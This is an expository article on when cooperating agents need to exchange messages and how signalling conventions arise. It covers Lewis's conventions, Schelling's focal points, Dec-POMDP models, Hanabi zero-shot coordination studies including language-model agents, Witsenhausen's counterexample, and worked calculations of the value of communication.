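# When autonomous agents need to communicate, and how the need to coordinate gives rise to a signalling code

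## Agents, coordination and messages

Agents coordinate when their separate actions fit together, and communication is one way to achieve this. Drivers who meet on a country road can pass each other safely without exchanging a word, but two people carrying a piano down a staircase talk the whole way. Game theorists, philosophers, computer scientists and biologists have tried to explain when coordination requires communication, mostly using very small models. They have also asked how agents that start with no common language could develop one.

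An *agent* is anything that observes, chooses and acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does, given everything it has observed, and a *joint policy* is a set of policies, one for each agent. *Private information* is what one agent has observed and another has not.

The simplest teams have a *common interest*, meaning that each outcome is worth the same to every member. No member has a reason to mislead another, so failures come from what the members do not know or have not settled. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places pure common interest at one end of a range and pure conflict at the other, with a broad middle of mixed motives.

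### Two small games

In the *scout and carrier game*, a load lies at one of two sites, north or south, with equal probability. The scout sees which site it is but cannot carry anything. The carrier has to walk to one of the sites without seeing where the load is. Both earn 1 if the carrier picks the right site and 0 otherwise.

In the *two doors game*, two agents see the same two doors, left and right. Each picks one without seeing what the other picks. Both earn 1 if they pick the same door and 0 otherwise.

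| Scout and carrier | Carrier goes north | Carrier goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Load is north | 1 | 0 |
| Load is south | 0 | 1 |

| Two doors | Second agent picks left | Second agent picks right |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks left | 1 | 0 |
| First agent picks right | 0 | 1 |

The two tables contain the same numbers, but they differ in who picks the row. In the scout and carrier game, chance picks the row before anyone acts, and the scout has seen the result. The carrier doesn't know it, but could find out by looking at the north site. In the game with two doors, another agent picks the row at the same moment, and neither agent has seen anything that the other has not. Looking more closely at the doors wouldn't help, because the agents need to agree on their choices.

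The two doors game is the simplest example of a *coordination problem*, a situation in which each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and more than one joint choice would work. Other examples are choosing which side of the road to drive on and choosing between shaking hands and bowing. Agents can also coordinate by doing different things, as when one dancing partner steps forward and the other steps back. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 book on convention around such problems, and *Convention for One* (2026), a short paper in his tradition, uses the matching game above as its central case.

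The scout and carrier game as it stands is not a coordination problem, because only one choice is right wherever the load lies. It becomes one if the scout gets a lamp that can show red or blue. Red for north and blue for south would work, and so would the reverse, so each agent's best rule depends on the other's. *Convention for One* makes this point about the signalling game, the game-theoretic form of the same set-up, in which one player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other acts on it. A channel that could let the carrier learn where the load is therefore creates a problem like that of the two doors, because the pair must settle what the colours mean.

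A *convention* is a settled way of solving a recurring coordination problem, which people keep up because everyone expects the others to follow it. Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, is stricter. Everyone conforms to the regularity and expects everyone else to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and prefers that everyone conform as long as at least all but one do. There is also an alternative regularity that everyone would have preferred to keep, on the same condition, had it been the one in force. All of this must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The requirement of an alternative captures why conventions are arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked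 as well.

*Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions, although Lewis had groups in mind. One of its examples is a scout and carrier game with one player. Kate often wakes at night and takes a pill that she must take well before breakfast. By morning she cannot remember whether she took it, so she starts tipping the bottle over after taking the pill. Earlier Kate knows something that later Kate needs, and an overturned bottle could just as easily have meant that she had not taken the pill. The paper concedes that calling this a convention is partly a matter of taste, since some people hold that conventions need groups by definition. Still, the example is a useful guide to dividing a situation into agents, which depends mainly on who has observed what when the time comes to act, and only secondarily on the number of bodies.

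### Messages, cues and signals

A *message* is an act whose only effect is on what another agent observes. For example, texting a friend the platform number does not affect the train, and switching on the scout's lamp does not move the load or the carrier.

People also learn a lot from things that were not meant to inform them. An office worker in a windowless room sees colleagues come in with wet umbrellas and concludes that it is raining. The umbrellas are a *cue*, something an agent can learn from although it was not there to inform. A *signal*, by contrast, is an act or mark that an agent produces because of its effect on a receiver who has come to respond to it, as when a dog bares its teeth at a rival.

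Biologists draw the line between cue and signal by asking what each side's behaviour evolved for. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, sets out the scheme, which he takes from Thomas Scott-Phillips, a researcher on the origins of communication:

| | Did the sender's act evolve for its effect on the receiver? | Did the receiver's response evolve to be affected by the act? |
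|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes |
| Cue | No | Yes |
| Coercion | Yes | No |

A push is coercion in this technical sense because it moves the other animal even though that animal has no adaptation for responding to pushes. A predator's height is a cue because prey may treat a tall animal as dangerous, although its height did not evolve to warn them. The scheme also applies to people and computer programs, where learning or agreement can take the role that natural selection has in dogs.

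A message is defined by its physical effects and a signal by how it came about, so the two do not always go together. If the scout flicks the lamp at random, or the carrier has never learned to watch it, the flashes are messages but not signals. Conversely, Smit's examples include animals that mark their territory with urine, which is a signal but also empties the bladder.

The urine probably began as a cue. In the account Smit reports, an animal far from the centre of its territory urinated out of fear, and others that came by learned of its presence. Selection then acted on both the animals that urinated and those that came by, until the by-product became a marker. Scott-Phillips, in *The evolution of communication*, gives a general reason to expect this order. A signal and a response are each useless without the other and are unlikely to appear at the same time, so one must already exist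 for some other reason.

In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) simulated pairs much like the scout and the carrier, and a cue of this kind evolved. A sender and a receiver moved around a ring with five foraging sites, only one of which held food at any time. Only the sender could perceive the food, and its signal reached the receiver only while both were in a nest on the ring. A pair's score was the share of time the receiver spent at the right site. The researchers expected the pairs to use signal strength, which the sender could vary freely, as their code. After 25,000 generations of selection, none of the 40 populations showed a consistent link between signal strength and the site of the food. Most receivers instead relied on how late the signal began, which depended on when the sender got back to the nest.

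A sender returns sooner from a near food site than from a far one whether or not anybody is waiting, so the delay carried information before it had any communicative purpose. Consistent with this, populations rose above the best score possible without communication only 1.4 generations, on average, after the senders' timing first began to vary with the food's location. When the researchers artificially shifted the start of the signal, performance fell in 38 of the 40 populations.

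### The standard model of a team

The *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or *Dec-POMDP*, is computer scientists' standard model of a team whose members share one reward but each see only part of the situation. At every step, the world is in some state, which the agents may see in part or not at all. The agents act simultaneously, each choosing an action based on its own past observations. The state then changes, possibly with some randomness, in a way that depends only on the current state and the agents' actions (the "Markov" property). Each agent receives its own new observation, and the team receives a reward.

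*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines the model as a list of parts. For the scout and the carrier, the parts are as follows.

- **Agents.** The scout and the carrier.
- **States**, with a probability of starting in each. The load is north or the load is south, each with probability one half. A third state, "finished", serves for when the carrier has walked.
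- **Actions** for each agent. The carrier can wait, go north or go south. The scout can only wait.
- **Transitions**, written T(s, a, s′): the probability that state s turns into state s′ when the agents take the joint action a. While the carrier waits, the load stays put. Once the carrier walks, the game is finished.
- **Observations** for each agent, with their probabilities given the actions taken and the state that results. The scout sees "north" or "south", and the carrier sees the same blank in both cases. Each agent also gets a first observation before anyone acts, which Amato notes as a variant of the definition.
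- **One shared reward**, R(s, a). It is 1 when the carrier goes to the site that holds the load, and 0 in every other case.
- **A horizon**, the number of steps until the end, or a **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two steps are enough for this game.

A local policy takes an agent's own history of actions and observations and returns an action. The value of a joint policy is the expectation of the team's total reward, R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + …, and solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest value. In this game the carrier observes only blanks, so its policies can differ in when and where it walks, but none of them can make that choice depend on where the load is.

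Such problems are hard because agents have private information. Amato points out that if every agent saw the whole state, one could plan for the team as if it were a single agent and then give each member its part of the plan. Without that full view, the computation needed to find the best joint policy grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case.

In most tasks of practical interest, agents lack both a fact they need and an agreement about what to do. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, use the example of two robots on a grid that must meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but cannot see the other, and moves sometimes fail. It would help each robot to know where its partner is, and the two must also settle on the same meeting place out of many. A robot's own position can be a cue to its partner's. If some squares have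 room for only one robot, a robot on such a square knows that its partner is somewhere else.

Goldman and Zilberstein assume that the agents can share everything while they plan, and that the restrictions apply only once they act. This is reasonable for robots from one laboratory, but it makes the two doors game trivial, because agents who can meet beforehand will agree on "both left".

Goldman and Zilberstein extend the model to a Dec-POMDP-Com by adding an alphabet of messages and a cost for each, including a free null message for staying silent. The cost may represent bandwidth, the effort of computing what to send, or the risk that a competitor is listening. At every step, the agents act, then observe, then send messages that arrive at once. Each agent has one rule for acting and another for sending. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) defines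 the sending rule as one that assigns a message to every possible sequence of observations and messages received.

In the running example, the scout gains two actions, "show red" and "show blue", and the carrier gains two observations, "red" and "blue". The colour does not affect the transitions, and the reward changes only by the penalty for using the lamp, if there is one. These signals therefore fit the earlier definition of a message. If the carrier waits one step before walking, it now has four ways to choose a site instead of two: always north, always south, north on red and south on blue, or south on red and north on blue.

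Adding messages to a Dec-POMDP is partly a change of notation. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), which presents a closely related model, classes the plain Dec-POMDP as a model without communication because it contains no set of messages. Amato observes, however, that messages can always be treated as further actions and observations in the plain model, with their costs included in the reward. Even without messages, one agent's ordinary actions may change what another observes, which Goldman and Zilberstein call indirect communication. Modelling the channel separately mainly makes it easier to ask how much it is worth.

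Real channels can also be slow, noisy or intermittent, and researchers have built a variant of the model for each case. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) point out in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* that in all these variants the agents' actions do not affect whether they can communicate later. In their own model, actions can have this effect. One application is a team of aircraft and boats evacuating patients with intermittent communication.

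Comparing a model of a team with and without a communication channel shows when the team needs messages. This depends on the value of communication, which is the best result the team can reach with a channel it can use without penalty minus the best it can reach with no channel.

The model is much less useful for explaining where a code comes from if nobody supplies one. Its alphabet is just a list of marks, and nothing in it connects red with north. Goldman and Zilberstein stipulate that their agents share a language, and leave to separate research the case where agents must work out each other's messages. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, criticize nearly all models of how communication emerges for building in part of it from the start, such as the channel, the roles of sender and receiver, or the form of the signals. In their own simulation,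 agents on a grid looked for food and had lights they could switch on or off, but the lights had no assigned purpose. When the agents began with no tendency either to use the lights or to move towards them, communication failed to appear in any of 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although it would have benefited them. It could emerge when the agents already lit up on finding food, or already moved towards lights.

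## Coordinating without messages

The value of a message channel to a team depends on how well the team can do without one. Agents that cannot talk may still share a rule, and they can learn a lot by watching each other or checking the state of the work.

### Conventions and focal points

Suppose that in the two doors game the first agent picks left with probability p and the second with probability q. They match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If either agent tosses a coin, this is one half, whatever the other does. With a rule fixed in advance, such as "always left", p and q are both 1 and the pair earns 1 every time. The rule contains no information about the doors. It works because each agent has it and can count on the other to have it too. Both must also understand it the same way, because if they face the doors from opposite sides of the wall, they earn 0 every time with "always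 left".

People can often coordinate without arranging anything beforehand. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people to name heads or tails and try to match an unseen partner. Of 42 people, 36 named heads. If a population splits this way, two people drawn at random from it match with probability (6/7)² + (1/7)², or about 0.76. Schelling also asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if neither could contact the other. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

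Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*, an option that stands out to each person and that each expects to stand out to the other. Focal points depend on shared background. His respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central. Hu, Lerer and colleagues observe in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) that focal points typically come from labels that already mean something to both sides. Two programs that each number the doors in their own order, and know them only by those numbers, have no such labels to rely on.

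David Lewis described three ways people come to expect the same solution: they agree on it, it stands out, or it worked last time. Precedent turns a lucky match into a convention, since a past success makes one option stand out the next time.

Craig Boutilier applied the idea to planning in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996). His agents share a reward and all see the whole state, so each can work out alone which joint actions are best. They can still fail to coordinate when several are equally good, as in the two doors game. Boutilier's remedy is to rank the agents, and each agent's actions, in an order that everyone knows. The first agent takes its highest-ranked action that belongs to any optimal joint action. Each later agent takes its highest-ranked action that, together with the earlier choices, still belongs to an optimal joint action. Every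 agent can work through this procedure alone and reach the same answer, so one convention settles every tie. In a 1999 paper he also let agents take the risk of a mismatch into account when planning. A team with no settled convention may then do better to avoid situations where it would have to guess.

A fixed rule is a drawback when a team needs variety. Ge and Ji (2024), in *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated agents that learn to push a box to a goal but cannot sense one another. Early in training the agents push at random, and opposite pushes cancel out. Ge and Ji gave all the agents the same table, in which each row lists how likely an agent should be to push on each side of the box. The procedure discards rows that put nearly equal weight on opposite sides. At each step the agents receive the same random number, which picks a row, and each agent draws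 its push from that row. The agents therefore try many directions but mostly the same one at the same time, and Ge and Ji report faster training. Similarly, if both agents in the two doors game can see the same coin toss, they can use each door half the time and still always match.

None of this helps the carrier find the load. "Always north" earns one half, the same as guessing. Boutilier's procedure avoids this problem only by assuming that every agent sees the whole state.

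### Partners who have never met

Conventions also fail when agents hold different ones, and programs that learn together readily develop their own. The standard demonstration uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. The deck has five colours and ranks 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour in rising order, for at most 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by using one of eight tokens to name a colour or rank and point out every matching card in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game.

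Hu and his co-authors trained Hanabi agents by *self-play*, in which one learning program controls all the players and improves them together. They trained twelve agents this way, varying only the random seed and the size and layout of the network. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners, but only 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs. In one bad pairing, an agent named the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

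Their remedy, *other-play*, addresses arbitrary choices of this sort. In their simplest example, two strangers must pick the same one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers gives a reward of 1, and matching on the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, because that gives the highest reward when the partner is a copy. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so two agents trained separately match with probability 1/9 and expect a reward of about 0.11. Other-play chooses the tenth lever, which gives 0.9, because it is the only one a stranger could single out.

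The general method starts from the *symmetries* of a game, the relabellings that leave everything important unchanged. Self-play searches for the joint policy that maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over randomly drawn relabellings φ. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so during training each player sees them under its own random relabelling. A private rule such as "blue means play your first card" then no longer helps.

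Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. When the network also learned to predict whether a card was playable, self-play agents already averaged 17.65 with separately trained partners, and other-play raised this to 22.07. Scores with the original partners barely changed. Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with the best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play agent was a fair baseline, since it averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed.

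Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on a symmetry the designer has listed. An agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", because swapping the colours doesn't change that convention. The worst partner among the other-play agents did this. In three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 with themselves but 17.36 with partners they had not trained with, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). The paper's method trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a player choosing at random had made them, so that a hint carries only its literal content. A second agent is then trained to interpret moves as if the first had made them, a third as if the second had, and so on. Because separate training runs start from the same base, they tend to arrive at compatible conventions.

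Researchers usually test such methods by pairing agents built from one laboratory's code, which could make the methods look better than they are. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, a cooperative game of grouping face-down cards by colour, and kept the 11 that learned to play competently. Agents scored 4.89 with unfamiliar partners from the same version and 4.85 with unfamiliar partners from another, so the usual test seems sound for this method and game.

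Agents that coordinate well with their own kind may not coordinate well with others. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write Hanabi-playing programs, test each program against itself and revise it for up to two hours. They compared the results with earlier methods and with two kinds of outside partner, bots trained on records of human games and a bot programmed with conventions that a community of human players publishes and teaches.

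| Two-player Hanabi, average score | With itself | With a separate run of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows published conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules and published conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
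| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The off-belief agents play almost perfectly with one another and very badly with the convention-following bot. That bot scores 21.05 with itself. Reading a description of the conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the bot by more than five points. The best results came from a neural network that trained by self-play and was penalized for departing from the moves of GPT-6 Astra's program, which supplied the conventions.

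Some partners can also settle on a convention while they play. Chirra and colleagues tested this in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen with layouts designed for the purpose. On one layout, self-play agents scored 194 with their own partners and −30 with strangers, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 231 and 218.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found much worse results with earlier language models in a game similar to the scout and the carrier. Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off with no penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which lowers the pair's reward by 5. The pair gains 10 if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Either player can also withdraw for a small reward. Using the light earns 10 if both players agree on what it means,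 but 0 on average if Bob reads it correctly only half the time. Removing the wall earns a sure 5, so the light is better on average only if the chance that Bob shares Alice's code exceeds three quarters.

Most of the models used the light anyway, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that neither code had an inherent advantage, then chose "on" for cat as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention. Two much smaller models took the sure 5. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same short statement of general coordination principles, they consistently took the sure 5. The newer models in their tests were mixed, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. The contrast with the kitchens may come from the games themselves, because a kitchen has a layout and a course of play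 that partners can use to find a common solution, and the coding agents had time to experiment, whereas nothing about a light makes it mean cat rather than dog.

### Informing by acting

An agent that can't send messages can still choose its ordinary actions partly for what a partner will see. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published the classic example in 1968. In it, a state starts as a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees the state exactly and may shift it by any amount u, but the shift is penalized. The second controller sees the shifted state with added noise of standard deviation 1, and may shift it again without penalty. The team's total penalty is 0.04u² for the first shift plus the square of the final state.

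A policy is *linear* if each controller shifts the state in proportion to what it observes. In many control problems with normally distributed noise and squared costs, the best policy is linear. Here, the best linear policy barely improves on leaving the first controller idle. If the first controller stays idle, the second can subtract its best estimate of the state, and the expected cost is 25/26, or 0.9615. If the first controller cancels the state, the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that the best linear policy has an expected cost of 0.96. Two linear policies achieve this, one in which the first controller barely moves the state and one in which it cancels nearly all of it.

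Suppose the first controller moves every positive state to +4 and every negative state to −4. The second controller knows this rule, so it needs only the sign of the state. It subtracts 4 if its reading is positive and adds 4 if it is negative. It goes wrong only when noise of more than 4 flips the sign of the reading, which happens about three times in 100,000. The first controller's average squared shift is 4² − 2 × 4 × 5 × √(2/π) + 5², or about 9.09, which contributes 0.3634 to the total cost. With a generous allowance for wrong readings, Zhu and Başar put the total below 0.3742.

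| Policy | Cost of the first controller's shift | Error left at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller idle | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear policy (the one with the smaller shift) | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| First controller cancels everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two levels, +4 and −4 | 0.3634 | under 0.0108 | under 0.3742 |
| Several levels, from a computer search | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

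The last row comes from *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012), which improved one controller's policy while holding the other's fixed, then swapped them, and repeated this many times. The first controller ended up with four levels on each side of zero, each sloping slightly. With more levels, the first controller needs smaller shifts, but the levels are closer together, so the second controller confuses them more often.

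The first controller shifts the state to one of a few recognisable values, so the second controller can tell where it is. If the first controller could send the exact state without adding to the cost, the cost would fall to 0. The value of communication is therefore at most 0.1669 here, although comparing that case with the best linear policy would put it at 0.96. Any test of whether a team needs messages has to allow for what its members can convey through their actions.

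Signalling of this kind helps only in some versions of the problem, and Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, worked out exactly which. If the starting state has a standard deviation of one half or less, with noise of standard deviation 1, the linear policy is optimal however heavily movement is penalised. For larger starting standard deviations, every optimal policy is nonlinear when the penalty is below a threshold. They write the weight of the penalty as k², so the standard case has k = 0.2. For a starting standard deviation of 5, their formula gives a threshold of about k = 1.98, roughly ten times that value. They also prove that in the nonlinear region no optimal policy for the first controller consists of finitely many polynomial pieces, which helps to explain why nobody has written one down.

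Hanabi players do the same thing with cards. Suppose the red stack is empty and Alice hints "red" to Carol, whose only red card is a 2. Bob moves next and can see Carol's hand. The hint would be wasted if Carol could not soon play the card, so by convention Bob concludes that his own newest card is the red 1 and plays it, although he has received no hint about it. Carol can then infer from Bob's play that her red card is the 2. Players call this move a *finesse*. The programs that Chirra and colleagues obtained from language models also used it, after the models had read the published conventions.

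Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much information of this sort passes between players. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In their example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5, and the red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3. Eight copies of possible cards are still out of sight and three would fit, so the predicted chance of failure is five in eight. Their *convention gap* is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one. Across 9,017 plays in 425 recorded games between people, it was 26.2 percentage points, and for cards that no hint had pointed to, it was 46.

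If the shuffle was fair and the players had no outside information, a gap shows that partners' choices conveyed more than their literal content. It does not by itself prove that there was a convention, since a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a gap. It does not measure skill either. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), level 5 off-belief agents had a smaller gap than people, 21.7 points, but scored 24.16 against an average of 18.52 in the human games. People's gap exceeded the agents' by the most when a hint pointed to one card and the player then played another. After colour hints of this type, people's gap was 61 points and the agents' was 14.

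Fukushima and Puphal also barred the agents from making plays of particular kinds. Barring one kind lowered the score little more than barring equally common plays at random, because the agents conveyed the same information in other situations. Barring several kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from barring each kind separately added up to 0.77. The agents' conventions seem to form a system in which some can make up for the loss of others.

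### Traces in the work

Agents can sometimes coordinate by responding to the traces that earlier work leaves behind. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word *stigmergy* in 1959 for the way termites build. A termite leaves a pellet of scented material, the scent attracts others to add theirs in the same spot, and a structure rises without any termite having a plan for it.

Tucker Balch and Ronald Arkin tested what messages add in such cases in *Communication in Reactive Multiagent Robotic Systems* (1994). They ran thousands of simulations, and trials on real robots, with three tasks. Robots had to find objects and carry them to a base (foraging), find objects and work on them where they lay (consuming), or pass over all of the ground, as if mowing a field (grazing). Depending on the run, the robots sent nothing, only whether they were searching or had found something, or the location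 of what they had found.

Messages clearly sped up foraging and consuming, and the simplest messages did nearly as well as the richer ones. Messages hardly helped in grazing, because a robot could see which ground another had already covered, so a message could add little. In foraging and consuming, a robot out of range of an object could not see that another robot had found it.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, which schedule meetings in a limited number of rooms without sending each other messages. The agents work on one shared schedule. A scoring function rates each part of it, for example by counting double bookings, and agents propose changes to the parts with the worst ratings. The system applies only changes that improve the score, and picks the best one when proposals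 conflict. Ratings decay over time, so no part counts as permanently finished.

In 1,350 trials, 270 for each of five methods, this approach solved 48.5% of the problems. Agents that discussed the schedule in conversation solved 11.1%, and a hierarchy with a manager solved 1.5%. On easy problems the shared schedule solved 86.7%, against 33.3% for the next best method. The decay of ratings may have helped a little. The solve rate was 96.7% with decay and 86.7% without it, but with 30 runs of each version the difference could have been due to chance.

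These figures do not isolate the effect of silence, because the silent agents also had a score that showed where the faults were and a filter that rejected bad changes. Rodriguez names the lack of such a score as a weakness of the conversational methods. Scheduling also suits the silent approach because repairing one part of a schedule rarely causes problems in distant parts. As in Balch and Arkin's field, an agent can see nearly everything it needs to decide what to do next.

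### What silence costs

Conventions work only among agents who have already agreed on them, and reaching that agreement takes effort. Hanabi players have to write their system down and teach it. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, published conventions helped Claude Fable 5.1 a lot with one bot but slightly lowered its score with the bots trained on human games, from 19.34 to 18.17.

Informing by acting also requires agreement. In Witsenhausen's problem, suppose the first controller moves the state to +4 or −4, but the second assumes it did nothing and so subtracts 25/26 of its reading. The final error is then about 0.95, and the penalty for the shift is 0.36. The total of 1.31 is worse than if the first controller had left the state alone.

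Other methods need something that all the agents can observe. Boutilier's agents must see the whole state, and Rodriguez's must read the schedule and its ratings. Ge and Ji's robots need the same random number at every step. Someone must either broadcast the numbers, which takes equipment much like a message channel, or load the whole sequence into the robots beforehand, which is again prior agreement.

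An agent that informs by acting also gives up some of the value of the action. In the best policy that Kron and colleagues found, the first controller's shifts account for 0.1348 of the total cost of 0.1669, about four fifths. Zhu and Başar examined a longer chain, in which a middle controller reads the first one's signal through noise and passes it on by its own shift. The best linear policy they found divides the work between these two controllers, and its total cost is 6.3% lower than when both stay idle. But when they added a penalty for a nonzero state after the first shift, at only about 1% of the rate applied at the end, this relay was no longer the best linear policy.

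## When a message is necessary

The value of communication is V₁ − V₀. V₀ is the highest expected reward a team can reach without a message channel, using any joint policy, including those that rely on conventions or informative actions. V₁ is the highest expected reward it can reach with a channel that carries no penalty for use.

A message is strictly necessary when no message-free joint policy can reach the team's goal. It is necessary in a weaker sense when the best message-free policy does worse than the best policy with messages, so that V₀ < V₁. If the carrier has to find the load every time, the pair strictly needs a message. The pair can succeed without one if finding the load half the time is enough, although a message would still improve its results. When V₀ = V₁, communication is optional.

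V₁ is never below V₀, because a team can leave its channel unused. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a receiver acting alone with one that gets a short message and one that gets everything the sender has. It explicitly assumes that a receiver that can process a message can also ignore it. The guarantee covers only the best policies. Agents that learn by trial and error may not find them, so a trained team can score lower with a channel than without one.

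Both values also assume that the team can agree on a joint policy beforehand, so a message is worth nothing in the two doors game. If two strangers had no common rule, one of them saying "left" would raise the result from one half to 1, provided the other understood the word. So strangers may need to talk even when they all see everything.

### The carrier's case in numbers

Without a message, the carrier succeeds half the time however it chooses. A lamp and an agreed code raise its success rate to 100%, and the message needs to carry only one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

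Now suppose the carrier has a sensor that points to the right site with probability q, where q is at least one half. Following the sensor earns q on average, so a message is worth 1 − q. If the sensor is right nine times in ten, a message is worth 0.1.

Knowing where loads usually lie has a similar effect. Suppose the load is north with probability p, where p is more than one half, and the sensor reads "south". The chance that the load is south and the sensor is right is (1 − p)q, and the chance that the load is north and the sensor is wrong is p(1 − q). Going south is better only if the first is larger, which requires q to be greater than p. Acting alone, the carrier can therefore choose correctly with probability at most the larger of p and q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the sensor never changes the carrier's choice, and a message is worth 0.2 with or without the sensor.

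An agent with no sensor that must choose among K equally likely sites guesses correctly with probability 1/K, so a message identifying the correct site raises its probability of success by 1 − 1/K. That increase is 0.75 for four sites and 0.99 for a hundred.

### Four conditions

The message has value in this game because the scout has private information, the carrier's best action depends on it, the carrier cannot get it in time by other means, and a wrong guess leads to a loss. The message would have no value if any of these conditions failed.

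If the scout can't see the load, neither agent knows anything about it, so no message can raise the result above one half. If the carrier can see the load too, the scout has nothing to add. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe state more generally that messages make no difference to a team's best result if every agent sees the whole state, or if no agent observes anything.

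A scout may also know things that don't affect what the carrier should do, such as the colour of the load. A weak second opinion can also make no difference. Suppose the scout has poor eyesight and identifies the right site with probability r, and that its mistakes are independent of the sensor's. When the scout and the sensor disagree, the carrier should trust the more reliable of the two, so the message raises its success rate from q to the larger of q and r. A scout that is right 70% of the time doesn't help a carrier whose sensor is right 80% of the time, although each report carries information. Goldman and Zilberstein's robots, which have to meet on a grid, provide another example. If they can meet only at the lander that brought them, each robot's best move is towards the lander wherever its partner is, so each can plan alone.

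The carrier might get the information in other ways. It could have a perfect sensor, or infer the site from the plan, for example if both agents know that loads go north on even days and south on odd days. It could also watch the scout, if the scout can stand next to the load. All of these take time, though, which may matter. Suppose fog hides the sites for n steps, while a message would arrive at once. With a discount factor of γ, a carrier that waits for the fog to lift earns γⁿ, and one that guesses immediately earns one half on average, so the message is worth 1 minus the larger of the two. If γ is 0.9, the message is worth 0.1 when the fog lifts after one step and 0.47 when it lifts after six. If the fog lasts seven steps or more, the carrier does better to guess, and the message is worth one half.

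Finally, suppose that a carrier that goes to the wrong site can still walk to the other one, but then earns 1 − c instead of 1, where c is between 0 and 1. Without a message, it earns 1 half the time and 1 − c the other half, so the message is worth c/2, which is zero when c is 0. Suppose instead that a wrong choice loses 1, and that the carrier can stay at home and earn 0. Guessing then earns 0 on average, the same as staying at home, so the message is worth the full 1.

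### What a team gains by sharing everything

Pynadath and Tambe proved that if messages are free, arrive at once and are never garbled, and each agent can send its whole observation at every step, no sending rule does better than telling everyone everything. Suppose a team uses some other rule, which may include silence or even lying, and then switches to sharing all its observations. Each member can now work out what the others would have sent under the old rule, and act as it would have in response. The team therefore does at least as well as before, although its messages may include a lot that nobody needs.

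Once every agent has the same history of observations, the team can plan like a single agent with many sensors and actuators.

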